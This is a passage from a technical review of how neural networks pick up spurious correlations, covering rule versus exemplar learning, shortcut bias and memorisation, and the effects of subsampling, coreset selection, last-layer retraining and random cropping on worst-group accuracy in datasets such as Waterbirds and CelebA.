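where *S* is the salience of a single item. Suppose that *S* is 0.4 and zero is the only anchor. Then *m* is 0.67, and the model answers 4.7 for the new pair 3 and 4, although it has learned every training pair perfectly. With −1, 0 and 1 as anchors, *m* rises to 0.86 and the answer to 6. The leak disappears when *S* is 0.5, because nothing is then left for the exact pair.

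At the opposite extreme, a network acts as a look-up table. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that in a network with random weights and a standard design, salience shifts entirely to the exact combination as the number of layers grows without limit. Such a network would fit any training set but learn nothing about new combinations.

### Shortcut bias

The leak weakens the right answer, but the wrong answers come from a different effect, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call shortcut bias. In the three-object example, calling diamonds "dax" and circles "fep" fits two of the three objects, and the model can memorise the purple diamond as an exception. Combining this strategy with the colour rule takes smaller weights than using the colour rule alone, so the fitted model partly relies on shape.

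They study a larger version in which a context cue determines which of two features gives the answer. In context 1 the first feature counts, in context 2 the second. Each feature has six values, three pointing to category A and three to category B. The hardest version of the task leaves out every case in which the first feature points to B and the second to A:

| First feature | Second feature | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | In training? |
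|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | Yes |
| A | B | A | B | Yes |
| B | B | B | B | Yes |
| B | A | B | A | No |

A model that ignores both features and answers "A" in context 1 and "B" in context 2 gets two thirds of the training data right, but every omitted case wrong. Kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on the omitted cases, depending on the salience of the different combinations. The failing models gave large weights to the context and to exact combinations, as expected if they used this shortcut and memorised the remaining third of the training data. In an easier version that omitted fewer combinations, context predicted only 9/16 of the training data, and far more models succeeded.

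Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained one type of deep network on images of handwritten digits and two others, a ResNet and a vision transformer, on small colour photographs. All of them scored above chance on new combinations in the two easier versions and below chance in the hardest. On the addition task, their answers were too close to zero, as the theory predicts, and more anchors reduced the error. The leak was also smaller when the two digits in an image were further apart, which made the network represent them more separately.

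The theory describes these networks only roughly. It assumes that similarities stay fixed, but training changes a network's representations. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that salience changed substantially in their digit-reading networks, which did not follow the formula for *m* exactly. Some simple deep networks had no leak on an addition task where the formula predicts one, and networks that learned their own features solved the matching task that kernel models cannot solve. Salience also did not predict errors across 1,800 models from earlier work that had learned to separate features such as shape and position. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models.

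### Memorising the exceptions

In the context task, the failing models combine a shortcut with memorised exceptions. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) argue that spurious correlations are so harmful because of this combination. In their simulation, a core feature always gives the right label, while an irrelevant feature is easier to learn but matches the label in 90% of the training examples. For cows and camels, the core feature would be the animal and the irrelevant feature would be the ground.

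Bayat and colleagues compared two versions of this data. In the first, the inputs contained only these two features. The model learned the ground first, but it could fit the 10% of exceptions only by using the animal, and it ended up classifying new examples of every kind correctly. In the second, each input also had random details of its own, like the particular pattern of pixels in one photograph. The model used these details to memorise the exceptions, so it could fit them without learning more about the animal, and it failed on new exceptions. They prove that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier trained on the second version makes predictions on new data that follow the irrelevant feature almost entirely.

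This qualifies the previous section's result that linear models have an EvR of zero. That result came from points with only two coordinates, where a linear model had no individual details to memorise, but real inputs nearly always have such details. The settings also differ because Bayat and colleagues included every cell in training, so the harm they describe can occur without an empty cell.

One test on real images used the Waterbirds dataset to estimate how much a network's confidence in each training image's label depended on having trained on that image. The dependence was greater for birds on the unusual background. This is consistent with memorisation, but one would expect somewhat greater dependence for any rare image, because removing it leaves fewer similar images to train on.

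They also designed a training method that discourages memorisation. Two helper networks each train on half of the data, and their mistakes on the other half show where the shortcut fails. The main network's training then concentrates on those examples. The table compares this method with ordinary training when the researchers could use cell labels to choose the best version of each model. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in CivilComments it is to judge whether an online comment is toxic.

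| Dataset | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, new method | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Worst-group accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 90.4% | 72.6% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 92.4% | 47.2% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 79.4% | 67.9% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments | 83.1% | 84.3% | 69.5% | 74.0% |

Worst-group accuracy improved on all four datasets, but average accuracy fell on three of them. The gains do not prove that memorisation caused the original failures, because the method also gives rare examples more influence, which could help for other reasons.

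Memorisation can be harmless too. In a regression task with noisy labels, Bayat and colleagues found that a model could learn the true curve and use small details unique to each training example only to fit the noise. It still predicted new points well. When those details were ten times larger, the model relied on them instead of fully learning the curve.

A network can also learn a shortcut instead of the real rule without memorising any examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer network that, unlike a kernel model, learns its own features. The correct label depends on whether two binary inputs are equal, while a third input agrees with the label in nearly all cases. Every training step uses fresh examples. They prove that the network learns the third input first, and that this suppresses learning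 of the real rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% where the third input agrees with the label and to 0% where it does not, even with roughly enough data to learn the rule if the third input carried no information.

The proof assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule but also keeps the shortcut. The proof therefore does not contradict the result of Bayat and colleagues, whose simulation had 10% exceptions. It suggests that preventing memorisation may not be enough when exceptions are extremely rare and the core feature is hard to learn.

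### Rules from weights, exemplars from context

Kernel models compare examples by construction, but neural networks don't have to. Chan and colleagues studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer can use information stored in its weights during training and information in its context, which is the text or examples it receives together with a question. Using the context doesn't change the weights.

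They first trained small transformers from scratch on artificial objects, each made of two lists of 32 numbers, one per feature, so that neither feature was easier to learn. To test learning from weights, they trained a network on partial exposure data and then showed it the missing combination. It followed the core feature every time. To test learning from context, they trained a network on sequences in which the objects and labels changed every time, so that it had to find each answer among the 12 labelled examples in the context. When they put partial exposure data in the context, the network chose equally between the two labels that similarity supported. It was not guessing at random, because it did not choose a third label that they had included as a check.

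Chan and colleagues also tested language models pretrained on large amounts of web text. Each object was a description made of a colour word and a shape word, and the labels were nonsense words. Because a model might favour one kind of word from the start, they used the cue-conflict condition as a baseline and measured how much more often the model followed the core feature after partial exposure. EvR instead uses zero-shot training as its baseline.

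A model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) favoured colour over shape in the baseline. After partial exposure, it used the core feature more often than in the baseline, whether that was colour or shape, so its behaviour was partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion parameters was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly like an exemplar-based learner. In the artificial task, adding layers did not make models more rule-based, but training them on sequences that required a rule did. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains a lot of rule-like structure, which only larger models pick up.

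These findings show that neural networks are not exemplar-based in general. The same architecture followed a rule or compared examples depending on where the information was, and its earlier training could change how it used examples in context. Dasgupta and colleagues measured small networks that learned by updating their weights, so their results are weak evidence of how a large language model will use a list of examples in a prompt.

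But rule-following from weights does not refute the kernel theory. In the worked example with equal similarities, the kernel model also gives the right label after partial exposure, though its output is weaker. Chan and colleagues counted labels rather than measuring output strength, used features of equal difficulty and added little noise, so a kernel model might also have passed their test. Harder conditions, such as those in the film reviews, could turn a weaker output into a wrong label.

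Later work on large models complicates the contrast further. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its context or through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. One dataset described fictional celebrities. For some of them, the name always came before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was nearly perfect with the dataset in context. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero because it always chose names that had followed a description somewhere in training, whichever celebrity the question was about.

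That error resembles a spurious association, since coming second in a training sentence has no bearing on whether a name fits a description. But the test measures whether a model can reverse a fact, and unlike partial exposure, it does not distinguish rules from exemplars. It does show that learning from weights is not reliably more abstract than learning from context.

The gap between learning in context and fine-tuning was smaller for simple comparisons between nonsense words. On a larger set of connected facts about 110 invented categories, the model did better than chance on reversed facts after fine-tuning alone, perhaps because other facts in the set supported the same answers. Context barely helped with categories about which the model had learned only one fact. When Lampinen and colleagues had the model draw inferences from the data in context and added them to the fine-tuning set,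 the fine-tuned model did better, in many cases better than it did from context.

### Made-up adjectives

The training data of a large language model is usually too big or too secret for anyone to compare rule-based and exemplar-based accounts of what the model learned. GPT-J's training data is public, so *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) could compare the two accounts by examining how GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns. English adds "-ity" to some adjectives ("available", "availability") and "-ness" to others ("selfish", "selfishness").

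They fitted a rule-learning model and an exemplar model to the adjectives and nouns in GPT-J's training data, then gave all three systems 50 made-up adjectives for each of four endings. The exemplar model was the Generalized Context Model, a descendant of Medin and Schaffer's theory. Each cognitive model had two versions, one that counted every word once and another that counted words as often as they occurred. The percentages show how often each version agreed with GPT-J's choice:

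| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, by frequency | Exemplars, each word once | Exemplars, by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

For the regular endings "-able" and "-ish", rules and exemplars predict the same nouns, so GPT-J's consistent behaviour on them is not evidence for either. For the irregular endings, the predictions can differ. For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule model predicts "-ity", because that is usual after "-tive", but GPT-J favoured "-ness", as did the exemplar model that took frequency into account. This is probably because of the similar word "manipulative": the training data contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times.

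Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy with stored words rather than by rules. They report that the frequency of individual words affected GPT-J's preferences even for regular endings, which a rule would not explain. But the comparison with made-up adjectives gives weaker support than their conclusion implies. For "-ive", the exemplar model's lead over the frequency-based rule model was not statistically significant, and even the best model disagreed with GPT-J on about 30% of the irregular adjectives. A learner that mixes rules with similarity, as Nosofsky and Palmeri proposed for people, might fit the data as well or better.

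## Subsampling: removing examples to balance or shrink a dataset

Developers remove training examples to weaken a spurious association or to make training cheaper. Either kind of removal can make a model depend more on an irrelevant feature.

The usual test case is Waterbirds, in which Sagawa and colleagues put about 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background. The training set has these cells:

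| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

The counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). Its table has the names of the birds and backgrounds the wrong way round, so the arrangement here follows the description by the dataset's makers.

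A classifier that used only the background would label 4,555 of these images correctly, or 95%. Cutting every cell to the size of the smallest leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, or 4.7% of the dataset, and the background matches the bird in only half of them. Doing the same to CelebA leaves 5,548 faces, or 3.4%.

### Why deletion beat reweighting in large networks

Instead of deleting 95% of the data, a developer could keep every image and reweight it. Reweighting divides each image's loss by the share of the dataset with the same combination of bird and background, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Earlier work on imbalanced data had concluded that reweighting was usually at least as good as deletion. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that reweighting was much worse than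 deletion in networks large enough to fit every training example.

When ResNets of increasing width were trained on CelebA with reweighted groups, the narrowest reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, but those wide enough to fit all the training images fell below 40%. When images were deleted instead of reweighted, a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. Its average accuracy was 88.9%, about the same as that of the narrowest network trained on all the images.

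Reweighting fails here because a network that has fitted every image has a loss close to zero on all of them, and multiplying that loss by 62 changes little. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, long training without regularisation leads to exactly the same boundary whatever the weights are, provided that some boundary separates the training examples perfectly. Deleting examples does change the result, because the model no longer has to fit them.

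Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models tend to learn the solution that requires the least memorisation, much as the kernel models in the previous section tend to learn small weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the bird is too blurred or unusual to classify in 10% of the images. A network that relied on the bird would have to memorise about 480 of the 4,795 images, while one that relied on the background would have to memorise only the 240 birds on unusual backgrounds. In the balanced set of 224 images, relying on the bird requires less memorisation, with about 22 images to memorise compared with 112 for the background.

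Their simulations fit this account. Increasing model size no longer reduced accuracy on the rare cells when all cells were made the same size, or when noise replaced the irrelevant feature. They also prove that a large enough linear model can do worse than chance in its worst cell, with or without reweighting, but the proof requires at least 2,000 common examples for every rare one, and Waterbirds has 19.

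*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a second explanation, based on support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it. If the data have heavy tails, meaning extreme examples are fairly common, a cell with thousands of images will usually contain more extreme ones than a cell with dozens. Those extremes can push the boundary into the region occupied by the smaller cell. The paper proves that, under these conditions, cutting all cells to the same size lowers the error in the worst-performing cell.

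Deletion's advantage over reweighting nearly disappears if the developer chooses carefully when to stop training. Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They tried 50 settings for each method and dataset, and kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% with deletion, 78.4% with reweighting and 73.5% with ordinary training. They still recommend trying deletion first, because an epoch took 5 minutes instead of 39 and the results depended less on the other settings.

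Ordinary training also did far better in this comparison than in earlier ones, with a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 85.5%, against 60.0% in the original Waterbirds experiments with standard settings. Deleting images improved on the tuned result by only 3.6 points, so much of the apparent benefit of balancing in other papers may come from tuning for the worst cell. This tuning needs validation data with cell labels. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for deletion and 15.6 for ordinary training.

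### What happens to average accuracy

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) report results on Waterbirds for several ways of choosing or weighting the training images. They also propose a selection method, explained later in this section.

| Training data | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All images, classes given equal weight | 81.15% | 97.97% |
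| All images, cells given equal weight | 89.98% | 98.20% |
| 10% of images, chosen at random | 62.15% | 96.69% |
| 10% of images, cells as equal as possible | 92.67% | 93.68% |
| 10% of images, chosen by their method | 91.91% | 92.83% |

Balancing a small subset raised worst-group accuracy by 11.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.3 points. Researchers usually compute the average on Waterbirds by weighting each group by its share of the training set, because the test set is more evenly mixed. If Fazla and Hashemi did this, birds on unusual backgrounds make up only 5% of the average, and the error rate for birds on their usual backgrounds must have risen from at most 2.1% to at least 6.2%.

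Part of this loss is unavoidable, because a model that ignores the background gives up a cue that still works on data resembling the training set. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves this kind of trade-off for regression models.

The second row of the table suggests that losing images matters more than losing the background cue. When every cell had equal weight and no images were deleted, average accuracy stayed at 98.20% and worst-group accuracy came within three points of the balanced subset's. That network may still have used the background somewhat, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two causes. But a developer who cares about both measures would have little reason to delete images in this case, provided training stops at the right time.

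### Balancing classes instead of cells

To balance cells, a developer needs to know the background of every training image. Without that information, a developer can still balance landbirds against waterbirds, because class labels are always available, but this may not help with the background.

On Waterbirds, that means cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113. A random cut would leave about 1,057 on land and 56 on water. The background would still match the bird type in 95% of the remaining images, but the cut would remove 128 of the 184 landbirds on water, which are the examples a model could use to learn that a bird on water is not always a waterbird.

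On CelebA, class balancing strengthens the association between sex and hair colour. In the full training set, only 24% of women and 2% of men are blond, so "not blond" is the best guess for both sexes. If enough non-blond faces were removed to make the two classes equal, about 65% of the remaining women and 11% of the remaining men would be blond. A classifier that labelled every woman blond and every man not blond would then be right 71% of the time, and the correlation between sex and hair colour would rise from 0.31 to 0.48.

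Idrissi and colleagues tested class balancing both by deletion and by changing how often each class appears in training. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Classes balanced by deletion | Classes balanced by reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 79.9% | 82.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 64.9% | 68.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 51.2% | 67.5% |

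The stronger correlation on CelebA did no visible harm. Blond faces are rare in that dataset, and giving them more influence may have made the networks more likely to classify anyone as blond, including men.

Subsampling did the clearest damage on CivilComments. Balancing the classes meant deleting 208,008 non-toxic comments from a total of 269,038, and worst-group accuracy fell by 10 points. The fall most likely came from losing 77% of the comments. The new class balance cannot explain it, because reweighting to the same balance raised worst-group accuracy by 6 points.

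The fall of 2.7 points on MultiNLI is probably chance variation between runs, because the dataset's three classes are almost the same size and balancing them removes only about 300 of 206,175 examples. The similar fall on Waterbirds may also be chance. According to Idrissi and colleagues, only the result on CivilComments differed significantly from those of the other methods that didn't use cell labels.

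### Balancing the wrong attribute

Developers often choose what to balance by finding a group the model does badly on. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than the other. Resampling the data by sex did not help. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays, and that the model treated these objects as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test data for the objects, the difference in accuracy between the sexes disappeared.

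Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. In the simplest, the model must label handwritten digits as even or odd. The background is black or white and matches the label in 87.5% of the training images. The ink is red or green. Ink colour does not predict the label by itself, but the background matches the label in 95% of the images with one ink colour and 80% of those with the other. The other three datasets follow the same pattern with X-rays, faces and online comments. The test sets contain every combination equally often.

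They then trained models with four standard methods for reducing bias, varying only which groups the methods had to treat equally. Two methods change the influence of training examples and two change the model, so none deletes images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Grouping by the label and the background together often raised AUC, by more than 0.07 at best. Grouping by ink colour, or its counterpart in the other datasets, did worse than no intervention in 10 of 16 experiments. Alloula and colleagues report no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two unaccounted for. The largest fall in AUC was 0.14, with one of the methods that change the model.

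Balancing by ink colour does not help because red and green digits are already equally common, and each colour is half even and half odd. Equalising them leaves the training distribution unchanged, so the network still learns to use the background. This explains why the method does not improve on ordinary training, but it does not explain why the result is worse.

For the two methods that reweight examples, the average harm was small. The table gives the lower of the accuracies for the two values of the third attribute, which is ink colour in the digits:

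| Groups treated equally | Lower accuracy of the two |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% |
| Third attribute | 69.4% |
| Random groups | 69.3% |
| Label and background | 77.9% |
| Label, background and third attribute | 79.2% |

Balancing random groups did as badly as balancing the third attribute. Alloula and colleagues suspect that the methods themselves are slightly worse than ordinary training when the data are the same. Both falls are also only about one percentage point, which is less than the variation between runs. The main harm from balancing the wrong attribute here was missing a gain of seven to nine points, including a gain for the groups that the developer meant to help.

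Even the right pair of features can leave a problem behind. Suppose that 5,600 digits have the proportions above and that black usually goes with even. A developer deletes images at random until the four combinations of digit and background are equally common, but ignores the ink:

| | Red, before | Green, before | Red, after | Green, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even on black | 1,330 | 1,120 | 190 | 160 |
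| Odd on white | 1,330 | 1,120 | 190 | 160 |
| Even on white | 70 | 280 | 70 | 280 |
| Odd on black | 70 | 280 | 70 | 280 |
| Total | 2,800 | 2,800 | 520 | 880 |
| Background agrees with label | 95% | 80% | 73% | 36% |

The dataset now has 350 images of each combination of digit and background, and the background agrees with the label in exactly half of all images. But on a black background, a red digit is still probably even and a green digit is now probably odd. A model that combined the two colours could label 67% of the images correctly without using the digit's shape.

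Alloula and colleagues describe this as an unwanted correlation between the third attribute and the label. Their proportions don't quite produce that, since 260 of the red digits are even and 260 are odd. Ink colour alone doesn't predict the label. The new pattern appears only when the model combines ink colour with the background, so checking each feature separately against the label would miss it.

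Balancing all eight combinations would remove the pattern but leave only 560 images. In the experiments, it was barely better than balancing four (see the last two rows of the earlier table), so the leftover pattern seems to have done little harm. The leftover pattern might matter more if the third attribute were more strongly tied to the first two.

### Choosing a small training set by difficulty

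A coreset is a small part of a dataset that developers select in the hope that a model trained on it will do about as well as one trained on the full dataset. Most selection methods score each example by how difficult or unusual it is, then keep the hardest, the easiest or a mixture.

Selecting examples by these scores can unintentionally change the balance of cells. One common score, EL2N, is the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. A network that has begun to rely on the background gives a landbird on water a high score and a landbird on land a low one. Keeping the low-scoring examples therefore strengthens the spurious association, while keeping the high-scoring ones weakens it.

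In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a less biased subset also gives a more robust model. They divided the frequency of an irrelevant feature within a class by its frequency overall, and used the highest ratio as the bias level. In a version of Waterbirds with equally sized classes, 95% of waterbirds and half of all birds are on water, so the bias level is 1.9. A level of 1 means no association, and 2 is the maximum in this case.

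They trained classifiers on subsets of ten datasets. These are worst-group accuracies for five of them, when the subset was 40% of the data and EL2N supplied the difficulty scores:

| Dataset | Random | Cells as equal as possible | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |
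| CivilComments | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 46.0% |

On CivilComments, the hardest comments formed a less biased training set than a random selection, but the classifier trained on them was 14 points worse in its worst cell. Across all ten datasets, the hardest examples did better than a random subset on six and worse on three. Even deliberately balanced subsets did worse than random ones on three datasets. Reducing bias in the training set therefore helps in many cases but does not guarantee a more robust model.

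Hard examples helped only when the subset was large enough, above about 10% of the data on Waterbirds and about 40% on MetaShift and CivilComments. Difficulty scores tend to pick out mislabelled and very untypical examples, which are a larger problem when there is little else to learn from. To isolate this effect, Dharmasiri and colleagues compared the hardest examples with a random selection, taking the same number from each cell so that the level of bias was identical. Worst-group accuracy was similar or lower with the hardest examples on both datasets tested, Waterbirds and a set of car pictures.

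They also tested typicality scores, which are based on how far an example lies from the centre of a cluster of similar examples. Selecting by these scores hardly changed the mix of cells in realistic datasets, so it was less likely to strengthen a spurious association by accident. However, no way of selecting by them was consistently the most robust.

An image can be hard to classify for two reasons. A landbird on water is hard because the background suggests the wrong class, so training on it pushes the network to use the bird. A badly blurred landbird on land may be hard because the bird is unclear, in which case the network learns to use the background instead. Fazla and Hashemi cite a finding from *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) that even a few examples of the second kind can make a model rely mainly on the spurious feature. If that is right,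 a developer should remove hard examples of the second kind and keep those of the first, but can't distinguish them using a single difficulty score.

Fazla and Hashemi try to separate them with two networks. They train the first to learn the shortcut by giving more weight, after each pass through the data, to the examples it already fits best. The second learns to correct the first, which pushes it towards whatever the shortcut cannot explain. Each example is scored by its average loss over the training of each network. The method keeps examples with a high loss on the first network, since their background is probably misleading. It fills the remaining places from the rest, either with examples that have a low loss on the second network or, for small subsets, with examples of varied difficulty.

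On Waterbirds, a tenth of the data is about 480 images, and only 240 birds are on unusual backgrounds. If the first network finds most of those, about half of the chosen images will have an unusual background. The method then comes close to removing the association without using any cell labels. That would explain why its scores in the earlier table are so similar to those of the balanced subset.

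With 10% of the data, worst-group accuracy also rose on three other image datasets, from 56.61% to 83.37% on coloured digits, from 73.15% to 79.40% on MetaShift and from 66.00% to 84.27% on pictures of cars with misleading backgrounds. On MetaShift, the method beat a balanced random subset by nine points, so the choice of images within each cell seems to have mattered there. Average accuracy fell on MetaShift but rose on the other two. Fazla and Hashemi ran these tests only on images. In the coreset study, hard examples did worst on faces and two text datasets, and it is still unclear whether separate scores would fix those failures.

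### Retraining only the last layer

All of these methods are based on the assumption that the choice of training images determines which features the network learns. But according to *FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025), which summarises work by Kirichenko and colleagues, networks already learn both core and spurious features in ordinary training, and the problem is how the final layer combines them.

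For each label, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's representation. If some of the numbers describe the bird and others the background, a developer can keep the representation and change only these weights. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore train the network on all the data, then retrain only the last layer on a small set with balanced cells. This method, called deep feature reweighting, still needs cell labels for the small set, but the rest of the network learns from every image.

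The results on Waterbirds support the idea. Fazla and Hashemi quote a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% for last-layer retraining, about the same as for the best balanced subset, but with an average accuracy of 96.7%. Retraining only the last layer could not have produced these figures if the network had learned only about the background.

The method was less effective elsewhere. It reached 74.2% on the coloured digits, compared with 81.46% from giving every cell equal weight throughout training. On MetaShift, it scored 75.23%, about two points above ordinary training and within the variation between runs. On the car pictures, it improved worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.5%, still well below the 84.0% from a balanced subset. Colour matches the label in 99.5% of the digit training examples, so the earlier layers may not have learned the digits' shapes well. This explanation is inferred from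 the scores, which could also reflect differences in tuning.

Nanfack and Belilovsky studied a network trained on CelebA. For each image in a sample of blond men, they searched for the smallest set of internal units whose removal changed the network's prediction. These sets were smaller than those for images from other groups, which suggests the network had memorised these faces individually. Removing the units found for one such face improved worst-group accuracy on new images in about 75% of cases. This fits the view that the network had already learned something useful about blond hair and that memorised details were interfering with its use.

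They then trained a network in which each example could use a few units of its own, and switched those units off for testing. Worst-group accuracy stabilised at around 80%, compared with about 45% when the units stayed on. Training did not require cell labels or the removal of any images.

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) also leave the main part of the network unchanged. Within each class, they look for examples whose representations lie closer to the centre of another class, which suggests an unusual value of the irrelevant feature. They average these examples and the ordinary ones separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages so that both groups count equally, whatever their sizes. They use a simple transformation to move every example of the class towards that midpoint, then retrain the classifier. They report that this improves worst-group accuracy by an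 average of 20% over ordinary training. The method depends on the irrelevant feature being stronger than the core feature, because otherwise the unusual examples don't stand out.

Prior learning may also explain why a few hundred images can be enough. Idrissi and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These networks could probably recognise many features of birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. Cutting a dataset to 224 images could do far more damage to a network that had to learn those features from scratch.

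### Partial exposure or too little data

Dasgupta and colleagues held the total number of examples constant and measured the harm from an empty cell and a lopsided set of neighbouring cells. Ordinary cell balancing cannot create that situation, because it keeps the same number of examples in every cell, but it can hide an empty cell that already exists. If a dataset has no waterbirds on land and a program balances only the combinations it finds, the result is three equal cells. Land then appears only with landbirds, which is partial exposure, although a table of cell sizes would show equal counts.

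Shrinking a dataset at random mostly means having less data, which does the most harm in the rare cells. In the Waterbirds comparison, choosing 10% of the images at random lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points and worst-group accuracy by 19 points. Such a sample has nearly the same proportions as the full dataset, but a purely random one contains only about six waterbirds on land. A much smaller sample could easily lose them all, like the camels on grass in the invented table, but keep a few landbirds on water. The subsampling would then have accidentally turned a case of scarce data into one of partial exposure.

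Keeping the easiest examples is closer to the cue-conflict condition, in which both unusual cells are empty. When Dharmasiri and colleagues selected the easiest 10% of one set of car pictures, the bias level reached 2.0, so nearly every car appeared with the object that usually accompanied its class. Training on the easiest 40% of the coloured digits gave a worst-group accuracy of zero. The remaining examples barely distinguish a digit's shape from its colour, which explains this result without assuming an exemplar-based learner.

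A direct test for partial exposure would remove all 56 waterbirds on land from Waterbirds. One network would then train on the three remaining combinations of bird and background, and another only on the birds over water, with the same number of images and the same class balance. If the second network did better on waterbirds on land, as Dasgupta and colleagues' networks did on blond men, then training on landbirds on land would have hurt the first network in a way that lost data cannot explain.

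## Augmentation: when altered examples remove or add the wrong information

Unlike subsampling, augmentation changes the training distribution without discarding data. An altered copy usually keeps its original's label, but that label is wrong if the alteration removes what it refers to. Even correctly labelled examples can strengthen a spurious association when added, depending on which combinations of features they contain.

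Random cropping is the most widely used augmentation for images. Each time a photograph is used in training, the program cuts out a rectangle at a random position and resizes it to a fixed size. The rectangle covers a random share of the picture, from 100% down to a minimum that the developer chooses, usually 8%. One crop may therefore show a whole dog, and the next crop of the same photograph only its ear.

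### Classes that lose from cropping

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) measured how cropping affects individual classes by training 50-layer ResNets on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They lowered the minimum crop size in steps from 100% of the image (no cropping) to 8%, and averaged each result over 20 networks. Average accuracy rose as the crops became smaller, but accuracy fell from 62% to 40% on "academic gown" and from 68% to 46% on "barn spider".

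For each class, they also tested the hypothesis that cropping raises accuracy. They rejected it for 4.5% of classes at 95% confidence and 2.6% at 99%. If cropping had no effect on any class, chance alone would produce rejections for about 5% and 1%, so the 99% result is the better evidence of real losses. Newer designs had fewer rejections at 99% confidence, with 0.7% for a vision transformer and none for ConvNeXt, a more recent relative of the ResNet. Weight decay, which penalises large weights without altering the images, also had uneven effects. In the same test on the ResNet, they rejected the hypothesis that it raises accuracy for 15.3% of classes.

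The losses can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained only a new final layer on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with 10,000 classes. Accuracy on one of these classes was 70% without cropping in the original training and 30% with it. This is only one class out of 10,000, so it is weak evidence of how common such large losses are.

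They attribute the losses to altered images that no longer match their labels. When they gave crops of various sizes to six trained networks, average accuracy held up until the crop kept less than about 30% of the picture. Some classes needed only 8% of the picture, while accuracy on others began to fall at about 50%. Using the same minimum crop size for every class therefore leaves some classes with far fewer usable examples than others, even if all of them started with the same number.

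Part of the apparent damage comes from ImageNet's labels, which name only one object per photograph. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment and also scored the networks with newer labels that list every class human annotators accepted for an image. For the 50 classes that lost most accuracy by the original labels, the average loss shrank from 5 points to 1 with the newer ones. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points dropped from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. When the lower bound went from 70% to 8%, accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% by the original labels, but the 8% bound gave the best result for that class by the newer ones.

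Even the smaller losses may be slightly overestimated. Kirichenko and colleagues compared each class's accuracy at a bound of 8% with its best accuracy at any bound, so random variation between settings would make many classes appear to lose a little accuracy.

They then looked at which wrong answers became more common as the crops got smaller. Leaving out animals, whose labels contain many errors, they sorted the confusions in the most affected classes into four kinds:

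| Kind of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
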